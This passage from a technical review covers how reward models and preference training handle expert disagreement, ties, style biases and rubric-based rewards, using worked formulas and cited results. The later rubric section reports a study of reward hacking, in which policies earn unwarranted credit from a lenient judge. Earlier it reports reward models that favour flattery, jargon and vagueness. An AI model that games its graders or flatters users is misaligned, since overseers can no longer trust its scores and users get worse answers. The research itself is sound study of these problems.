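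These results are modest. An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one contested and one agreed pair, the model picks the contested one about six times in ten. Strongly contested pairs make up 11% of MultiPref. If the scores of contested and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about one in five of the 10% of pairs with the highest scores would be contested, compared with one in nine in a random sample. If the test set has the same share of contested pairs, it contains only about 55 of them, which puts the standard error of the AUROC near 0.04. The improvement over the Bradley-Terry model is probably real, but the ranking of the three new methods is less certain.

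Even a weak detector may be useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues applied the rating classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest scores. Twenty-one were risky requests that some models had complied with and others had refused, and eight were underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred compliance to refusal every time, and models that asked the user to clarify an underspecified request lost in five of six cases. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. They did not read a random sample of prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much the classifier improved the search.

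All of this requires labels from several annotators for at least some pairs, and Jha points out that few public datasets keep them.

### Simulated disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the cost of extra annotators by simulating them. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times with some randomness and turned the votes into a margin. If k of the n judgements favour one output, then

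$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A unanimous vote by the simulated judges gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts this margin from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model learns wider gaps for pairs on which the judges agree. One version of HelpSteer2-Preference did the same with the strength of human preferences.

To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs from six datasets and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. They also marked whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. The researchers then measured how well these estimates correlated with the reward model's predictions.

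| Pairs | Number | Standard reward model | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Answers that paraphrase each other | 26 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The lower correlation for prompts with several correct answers fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. The improvement from the margin is less certain, because a correlation based on 106 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.06, and results got slightly worse on two of the six datasets. The estimates are also guesses about other people's opinions rather than vote counts.

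Even with a margin of zero, a contested pair is trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on one person's label, which widens the gap between the two scores without limit. The method treats agreed pairs differently only by pushing their scores further apart. Ten answers from one language model also measure how much its output varies between samples, rather than how much programmers disagree. If the model reliably picks explicit code, the result would be 10–0 for A even if programmers were evenly divided.

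### Rewards with two peaks

A bell curve describes expert ratings poorly when the experts split into two camps. If half would rate B at 5 and half at 1, the mean is 3, and the curve assigns its highest probability to a rating that nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such splits in the HelpSteer2 dataset, where 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

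Their reward model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, and can produce a distribution of any shape. A language model converts the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by those numbers, until a reward remains. Repeating this with new noise gives a different reward each time, and 32 repetitions form a histogram that can have several peaks. A developer who needs a single score can take the average.

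The average works well as an ordinary reward. It scored 66.2 on a group of standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. The best single-score model in the comparison, which was trained on different data, scored 76.9.

The researchers also compared the histograms with repeated human ratings. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to shift by an average of 0.80 points on the 0–4 scale to match the human distribution. Using the dataset's overall distribution for every answer would require a shift of 1.03 points, so the model's predictions contain some information about individual answers. For correctness ratings, the model was better than this baseline by the same measure but slightly worse by two others.

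The histogram had separate peaks for 63% of the answers with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by no more than one point. As a yes-or-no test for divided ratings, separate peaks would have an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the rating classifier's 0.648. The two tests use different groups of answers, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that detection has improved much.

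The spread is more useful as a warning that the reward model may be wrong. When the researchers left out the 30% of comparisons whose two histograms overlapped most, accuracy on general helpfulness rose from 81% to 88%. A developer could send the omitted comparisons to experts. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average reward before choosing the best answer, which improved results by less than half a percentage point. The subtraction also penalises outputs that divide people, so a program that half the experts love could rank below one that everybody finds adequate.

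### Testing for ties with RewardBench 2

Most tests of reward models have one correct answer for each prompt, so they cannot show whether a model arbitrarily prefers some correct answers to others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset called Ties that tests for this. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct and several incorrect answers.

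The score combines two checks. Every correct answer must get a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Rewards of 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and −2 for D would pass both, because the correct programs differ by at most 1.0 and the worst of them is 2.2 above D. If C's reward were −1.5, the rewards would still pass the first check but fail the second, because the spread of 2.7 among the correct programs would exceed the gap of 0.5 between C and D. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy harder from C to A than from D to C.

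The published scores cover models released up to 2025.

| Reward model | How it scores outputs | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | Language model as judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained by Malik and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Distribution of rewards | 83.2 | 76.7 |
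| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model as judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average is far from the best on Ties. Predicting a distribution makes little difference here, since the two models based on Gemma 2 27B have nearly the same score. Training data can matter much more. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two preference datasets. Their best scores on Ties were 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both. A standard reward model can therefore learn to treat equally good answers alike, even though its formula doesn't allow for ties.

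However, "red" and "green" are interchangeable answers, and no expert would defend one over the other. A and B differ in ways that programmers care about, so a high score on Ties is weak evidence of how a reward model handles such pairs. Malik and colleagues chose tasks with objectively right and wrong answers, so the benchmark does not test contested pairs.

Several 2026 papers omit even this test. *EnGRICH* (2026) excludes the 102 prompts and evaluates on the other 1,763. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, also report only the other five subsets, because their judges have to select a single best answer. *VERA* (2026) keeps the subset but scores it by which answer the judge selects and ignores the gaps, so its results are not comparable with the published ones. *IRPM* (2026) treats ties as a defect. Its reward model gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of comparisons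 on other benchmarks, and averaging eight scores per answer broke most of these ties. Breaking ties makes sense if one answer is always better, but equal scores would be right for two equally acceptable programs.

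## What the trained model learns to do

If 60% of experts prefer one acceptable program and 40% prefer another, a policy trained on their preferences can learn to write the first program almost every time, rather than 60% of the time. The policy can also favour a program for a feature that the experts care little about, such as its length.

### From a 60–40 split to 98–2

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

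$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting model. Both terms are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing π₀(y|x)e^{r(x,y)/β} by its sum over all outputs gives a probability distribution, π*. Apart from a constant, the expression is then −β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. For any two outputs, the sum cancels:

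$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If experts prefer output A to output B in a share p of their labels, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels learns a reward gap of log(p/(1−p)). Training a policy on that reward with a KL penalty of weight β therefore multiplies the policy's initial ratio of A's probability to B's by the experts' odds, p/(1−p), raised to the power 1/β. Chen and colleagues use the same formula for the ideal DPO policy.

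A 60–40 split gives odds of 1.5. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so two programs that started equally likely end at 98% and 2%. The table shows A's share for other splits and values of β, also assuming an equal start and counting only A and B.

| Experts who prefer A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
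| 80% | over 99.99% | 94% | 80% |

With β = 1 the policy reproduces the experts' split, but the same β also applies to mistakes. At the earlier reward gap of 3.2 between A and the incorrect solution D, a policy with β = 1 would write D about once for every 25 times it wrote A. With β = 0.1 it would almost never write D. A developer can't use β alone to suppress errors while preserving the experts' split between acceptable answers.

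Training on a true tie between outputs A and B preserves the starting model's ratio of A to B, whatever the value of β. The trained policy produces an even mixture only if the starting model already did. If the starting model writes B nine times as often as A, the trained policy will too.

How developers combine labels matters less at low β than one might expect. In the Rao-Kupper example, forcing undecided experts to choose lowered the learned gap between A and B from 0.40 to 0.30, and discarding ties raised it to 0.60. With β = 0.1, the trained model produces A 98% of the time at a gap of 0.40, 95% at 0.30 and 99.8% at 0.60. To keep B above 10%, the gap would have to be below about 0.22, which corresponds to a split of roughly 55–45 between A and B.

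All of this describes the optimum, but real training stops before reaching it, and a policy that uses the same parameters for every prompt can't adjust each pair separately. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the policy, but we need experiments to measure how far a particular run gets.

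### When annotators favour the familiar

The tie in the first row of the table requires annotators to be indifferent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they rarely are, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. The researchers call this typicality bias and measure how typical a text is by its probability under the starting model. The reward then has two parts, apart from a term that is the same for every output:

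$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among outputs of equal true quality, the last factor is the same, so only the exponent changes their relative shares. Suppose the starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. The cubes of the shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the trained policy, which writes A 78% of the time, B 17% and C 5%, even though nobody has judged A to be better.

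The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one starting model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

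The correlation is solid, but it may reflect quality rather than bias, because the more typical of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organised. The worked example also makes the exponent look more precisely known than it is. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives 6.7, but *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For outputs of 100 tokens, the matching exponent is only about 1.06. An exponent that small would barely change shares of 50, 30 and 20%, although it can matter for longer texts whose starting probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

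The researchers also report that five models without preference training gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence about people because GPT-4 labelled one dataset and another mixes sources.

Experts may be less prone to typicality bias than other annotators. In the creative-writing studies, experts judged voice and imagery, while lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. But a programmer in a hurry could easily prefer the familiar loop in A to the dictionary trick in B only because it takes less effort to read.

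### How much variety training removes

Measurements show that models' responses often become less varied with training, but not that preference labels are the only cause. *Verbalized Sampling* tracked a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family through its training. It scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt, with similarity computed from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The score fell from 22.5% before any fine-tuning to 5.3% after DPO. Some of that drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which comes before DPO and uses no preference labels.

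Other studies also find mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on instruction following. It also cites Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO.

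The model can often still produce the lost variety. In one example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same pun each time. The researchers instead asked for five responses along with their probabilities. Average variety scores across the tested models were as follows.

| Task | One response at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
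| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by one to three points out of 100 compared with asking for one response at a time. Most of the gain comes from asking for several responses, and less from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, and sometimes worse. Still, the experiment suggests that a policy that writes A 98% of the time by default may readily produce B when a user asks for several solutions.

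Developers can also try to protect variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects good but rare responses as training examples, and other methods that give extra weight to unusual answers.

The best-known claim about lost variety is that different models give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared time to a river.

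Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was responses to unrelated requests, which share neither topic nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so an effect remains, but nobody collected human responses to the same requests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They do not dispute that responses about time are concentrated, since 80.5% of their own sample used the river metaphor.

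Neither study compares models before and after preference training. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why models are similar, and suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible causes. Their results are therefore consistent with the amplification formula but do not test it.

Their second finding is more relevant to expert labels. They collected 25 human judgements for each item, enough to estimate an even split to within about ten percentage points. Reward models and automatic judges matched human ratings less well on responses where annotators' preferences diverged, even when the responses were of comparable overall quality. If a reward model is least reliable on contested pairs, the gaps that training amplifies on those pairs may not reflect even the majority's preference.

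Trained models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared programs written by four small instruction-tuned models with passing programs that people had submitted to coding sites. For each model, they divided the average similarity between two of its programs by the average similarity between two human programs, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much. Before further training, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four ratios closer to 1. The comparison ignores comments, formatting and variable names, so it would miss much of what programmers disagree about.

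The researchers also prove that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward too much or too little variety. With limited data it can err either way, but the error shrinks as the model gets closer to the distribution it is learning from. By contrast, more preference labels would not correct a preference-trained model's lack of variety. If a million experts split 60–40 in favor of A, their labels would only give a more exact estimate of the reward gap of 0.41, and with β = 0.1 the ideal policy would still write A 98% of the time.

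### Adding tied pairs to DPO

The formula implies that training on a pair of equally good outputs should keep the policy at its starting ratio. Chen and colleagues tested this with the translation pairs described earlier and with summaries. For the summaries, they trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied. Ties made up half of the translation pairs and about 15% of the summary pairs.

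Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so one response in each tied pair was still labelled the winner. Adding such pairs lowered performance on both tasks, and the best systems all trained on clear preferences alone. The tied pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The drop in performance supports the common practice of discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers did so before DPO and that Qwen2's developers paired only the best and worst of several responses.

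The training records show that the tied pairs did harm by slowing the policy's progress on the clear pairs. The policy made almost no progress on the tied pairs themselves, presumably because their small differences followed no pattern it could learn. On new clear pairs, the average gap in implied reward at β = 0.1 was 2.4 with tied pairs in the training data and 8.2 without them.

The versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas did not have this problem. With the same tied pairs labelled as ties, they performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model.

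When ties were left out of training, the reward gaps for new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, against 1.3 with the tie-aware Rao-Kupper version. DPO's implied reward is β times a log-probability ratio, so a gap of 13.2 at β = 0.1 means that training changed the relative probability of two nearly equal translations by a factor of e¹³². A gap of 1.3 still corresponds to a factor of about 400,000. Small changes in word probabilities multiply over a whole sentence, but even the tie-aware policy considerably changed the relative probabilities of tied translations.

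These experiments measured task performance and distance from the starting model, but not the variety of outputs, so it is only an inference that a policy trained with ties would write both A and B. All of the experiments used automatic scores in place of human judgement. For translation, the same score defined the ties and measured success.

### Style as the deciding feature

When two outputs are equally good in substance, any gap in their rewards must come from something else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that might cause it: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, adding one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four public reward models then scored 100 pairs of responses for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

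The reward models favoured the altered response more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. They chose responses formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed with those choices. They chose longer responses 60.1% of the time. They failed most clearly on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

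The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. This slight lean in the labels became much stronger in the reward models. Across the five features, their choices on the altered pairs had an average correlation of +0.36 with the feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

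Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the preference for jargon again. Suppose a reward model learned exactly this 54.4% preference, and two versions of an answer were otherwise equal and equally likely at the start. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would use the version with jargon 85% of the time. The 85% figure is a calculation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues examined reward models and automatic judges without training a policy.

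They also tried to correct this by taking rejected responses that lacked a feature, having GPT-4o add it, and training the reward models further on pairs in which the altered response was labelled as the worse one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The method therefore works when a developer knows which features the reward model overvalues, but can increase disagreement when applied to other features.

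In expert labels on code, comments are the obvious place where a small bias could have a large effect. Programmers disagree about them almost at random, so the labels contain little information about how many comments are best. A slight preference for more or fewer, from a guideline or from a few experts who labelled many pairs, could determine how heavily the policy comments every program it writes.

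### Whether settling on one acceptable answer does harm

A policy that always writes A does nothing wrong if A and B are both acceptable and the need is single and fixed. Someone who wants to remove duplicates from a short list of numbers loses nothing by always getting A, and may gain, because code in a consistent style is easier to review. No one loses either if every expert who prefers B would also accept A.

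The reply is weaker when the right answer depends on something the prompt leaves out. Suppose 70% of users have long lists of numbers and need A, and 30% have nested lists and need C. If the experts' labels split in the same proportion, the policy with β = 0.1 will write A more than 99.9% of the time. Varying the answer at random would not help users who ask only once, because a policy that wrote A 70% of the time and C 30% would give the right program in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for one that always wrote A.

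The comparison reverses if users can try again. With two independent attempts, the mixed policy produces the right program at least once for 79% of users, while the other policy still fails the same 30%, however often they ask. A policy that asked what the list contains, or gave both programs with a note on when to use each, would be better than either. Experts who compare only A with C cannot reward those responses. The psychiatrists' task had the same gap, because they had to imagine who would read the chatbot's reply.

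Variety can also be the purpose of a request, as in brainstorming or generating training data. *Verbalized Sampling* measured how a lack of variety affects training data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the results. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 40.7%. It fell to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 had written the problems one at a time, but rose to 42.1% when GPT-4.1 had written them in lists and to 45.5% when it had also stated probabilities. The problems written one at a time may each have been acceptable, but as a set they were less useful for training.

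The most serious failure occurs when training pushes the policy past the acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every comment in a program. With β = 0.1, each comment multiplies a program's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. Even if each added comment halves the program's probability under the starting model, the net factor is 1.36, so every comment still makes the program more likely. Doubling β would lower that factor to 0.82 and keep comments rare, but a developer who does not know about the bias has no reason to do so. The policy would then keep adding comments for as long as the reward model rewarded them, even after no expert would accept the program.

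## Expert-written criteria in place of rankings

Instead of asking experts which output is better, a developer can ask them to write down what a good output has to do. The result is a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the weighted share of met criteria becomes the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

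$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A pass/fail label is the special case of a single criterion. One of their medical rubrics, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, gives five points for using the right formula for the bicarbonate dose, five for recommending a safe first dose, and two for noting how severe the condition is.

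### A rubric for removing duplicates

An expert might write these six criteria for the duplicate-removal task.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of each ordinary item | 5 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Keeps the original order | 5 | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Handles 100,000 distinct items within a second | 3 | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Handles nested lists | 3 | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
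| Spells out each step | 1 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Fits on one line | 1 | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.78** | **0.78** | **0.78** | **0.50** |

The three acceptable programs tie by design at 14 of 18 points each, and the incorrect one gets 9. An expert who only wanted to separate correct from incorrect programs could use just the first two criteria, which would give A, B and C a reward of 1.

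The tie among all six criteria depends on the weights, however.

| Change to the weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| "Spells out each step" counts 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| "Handles nested lists" counts 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| "Handles nested lists" and "Keeps the original order" count 1 each | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

An expert who gives speed and nested lists three points each has decided that they matter equally. A and C were hard to rank because they required the same judgement. In the last row, D gets a higher reward than C because its points for speed and brevity make up for returning the items in the wrong order.

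### How training uses small differences in points

Most studies of rubric rewards train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every output in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the rewards do not change the policy.

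Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, treat groups of outputs that all receive the same reward as wasted effort. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, a pass/fail reward will produce such ties in 43% of groups of eight. They propose a reward with many possible values instead. But when all eight outputs are acceptable, a tie has the advantage of leaving the policy's mix of outputs unchanged.

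Breaking the tie by a single point can have a large effect. Suppose "Spells out each step" is worth 2 points, and a group contains two copies of A, two of B and four of D. The advantages are 1.17 for A, 0.81 for B and −0.99 for D, so both acceptable programs become more likely. Once the policy has stopped producing D, a group of four As and four Bs gives advantages of 1 for A and −1 for B. Training then discourages B as strongly as it would an incorrect program. Bansal and colleagues mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation, which would keep a small difference in score from becoming a large difference in advantage.

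### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of expert-written rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these conversations, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases when grading the same answer on the same criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, and 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians who guessed at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Experts can therefore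 disagree considerably even about a single written criterion.

Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
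| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

We would expect this pattern if physicians fill gaps in a prompt with different assumptions, as programmers do when they compare A and C, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in overall strictness also explain little, since the physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the rest is specific to the case, and because no physician graded the same case twice, we can't tell how much of it comes from physicians grading inconsistently.

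### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. In one experiment, they used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% |
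| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

The main experiments used about 20,000 medical prompts with model-written rubrics, and the best method improved on direct ratings by up to 31% in relative terms.

With that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than a weighted sum of points. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed sums potentially brittle. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The exact weights may therefore matter little for average quality, even if they determine which of several acceptable answers the policy learns to give. The study shows that rubrics beat a judge's unaided rating, but it doesn't show whether they beat preference labels, because none of the comparisons included a reward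 model trained on experts' preferences.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report strong results with rubrics written entirely by experts. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 tasks, such as business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria per task.

| Test | Before training | After training |
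|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on new tasks of the same kind | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the first test, the small model almost matched a Qwen model about 60 times its size that had not had this training and met 73.9% of the criteria. Other teams built the second and third tests, so the gains are not limited to one company's idea of a good answer. The figures come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues advise treating them as approximate.

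The experts worked hard to make each criterion easy to grade. They graded a reference answer by hand, checked that the automatic judge agreed, then edited the answer so that the verdict should change and checked again. One criterion for poems was "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation until the expert defined alliteration more narrowly.

A policy can also learn to collect points without improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger models recheck the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. Typical errors were giving credit for half of a two-part criterion or for a claim the answer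 only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes similar errors in medical tasks as "vacuous credit". Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, both for training and for scoring their main results, so some of their gains may not reflect better answers.

A better judge reduced the problem but did not solve it. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria had positive weights, and the gains came mostly from criteria that reward including certain content. A rubric that rewards explanation in code but does not penalise padding could produce the same excess of comments as a biased reward model.

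### Why MKA's raters almost always agreed

A Google DeepMind benchmark published in November 2026 has the highest agreement on expert-written criteria. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks from 83 occupations, with 14,284 criteria weighted from 1 to 5. The tasks require visual material, such as building plans or X-rays, and the output is usually a file such as a report or spreadsheet. A professional with at least five years of experience wrote each task and its rubric, and a second expert in the same job reviewed the task.

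For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded one AI-made output against the rubric. Two experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time (kappa = 0.996). The automatic grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time.

The gap between MKA's 99.8% agreement and GDPval's 71% does not show that rubrics remove disagreement, because the raters had different tasks. GDPval's experts had to decide what mattered in a piece of work, how much it mattered and which output was better overall, whereas MKA's raters were given those decisions. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so a rater often only had to check whether a number in the file matched the number in the rubric. Singh and colleagues themselves say near-unanimity is to be expected from such factual checks.

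The study also left out criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, which make up 48% of the total and probably include more matters of presentation. But the researchers also removed some redundant checks that outputs had passed, which should have made agreement harder to reach.

HealthBench shows that using fixed criteria does not by itself produce agreement. Its physicians also marked each criterion as met or not met, but many of the criteria call for clinical judgement, and kappa was about 0.36.

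The disagreement may have moved to the writing of the rubric. Suppose one expert's rubric gives a point for spelling out each step, and another's gives the point for fitting on one line. Raters could agree on every verdict under both rubrics, yet the first would rank A above B and the second B above A. MKA's 99.8% measures reliability, which is whether repeated gradings give the same result. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) makes the general distinction between reliability and content validity, which is whether the criteria cover the right things.

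A fairer comparison with GDPval would have several experts independently write rubrics for the same task, apply all the rubrics to the same outputs, and measure how often the resulting rankings agree. At Surge AI, a second expert reviewed each rubric and a senior reviewer settled disagreements, much as in the adjudication of preference labels. This suggests that the rankings would not always agree.

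### Experts' stated criteria and their actual judgements

Rubrics also depend on experts being able to say what they value. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Nine experts scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers then asked the experts about their backgrounds and how they decided on scores. To make a language model imitate each expert, the researchers used AlphaEdit, a method for making targeted changes to a model's parameters, with either the expert's background alone or both the background and the stated criteria.

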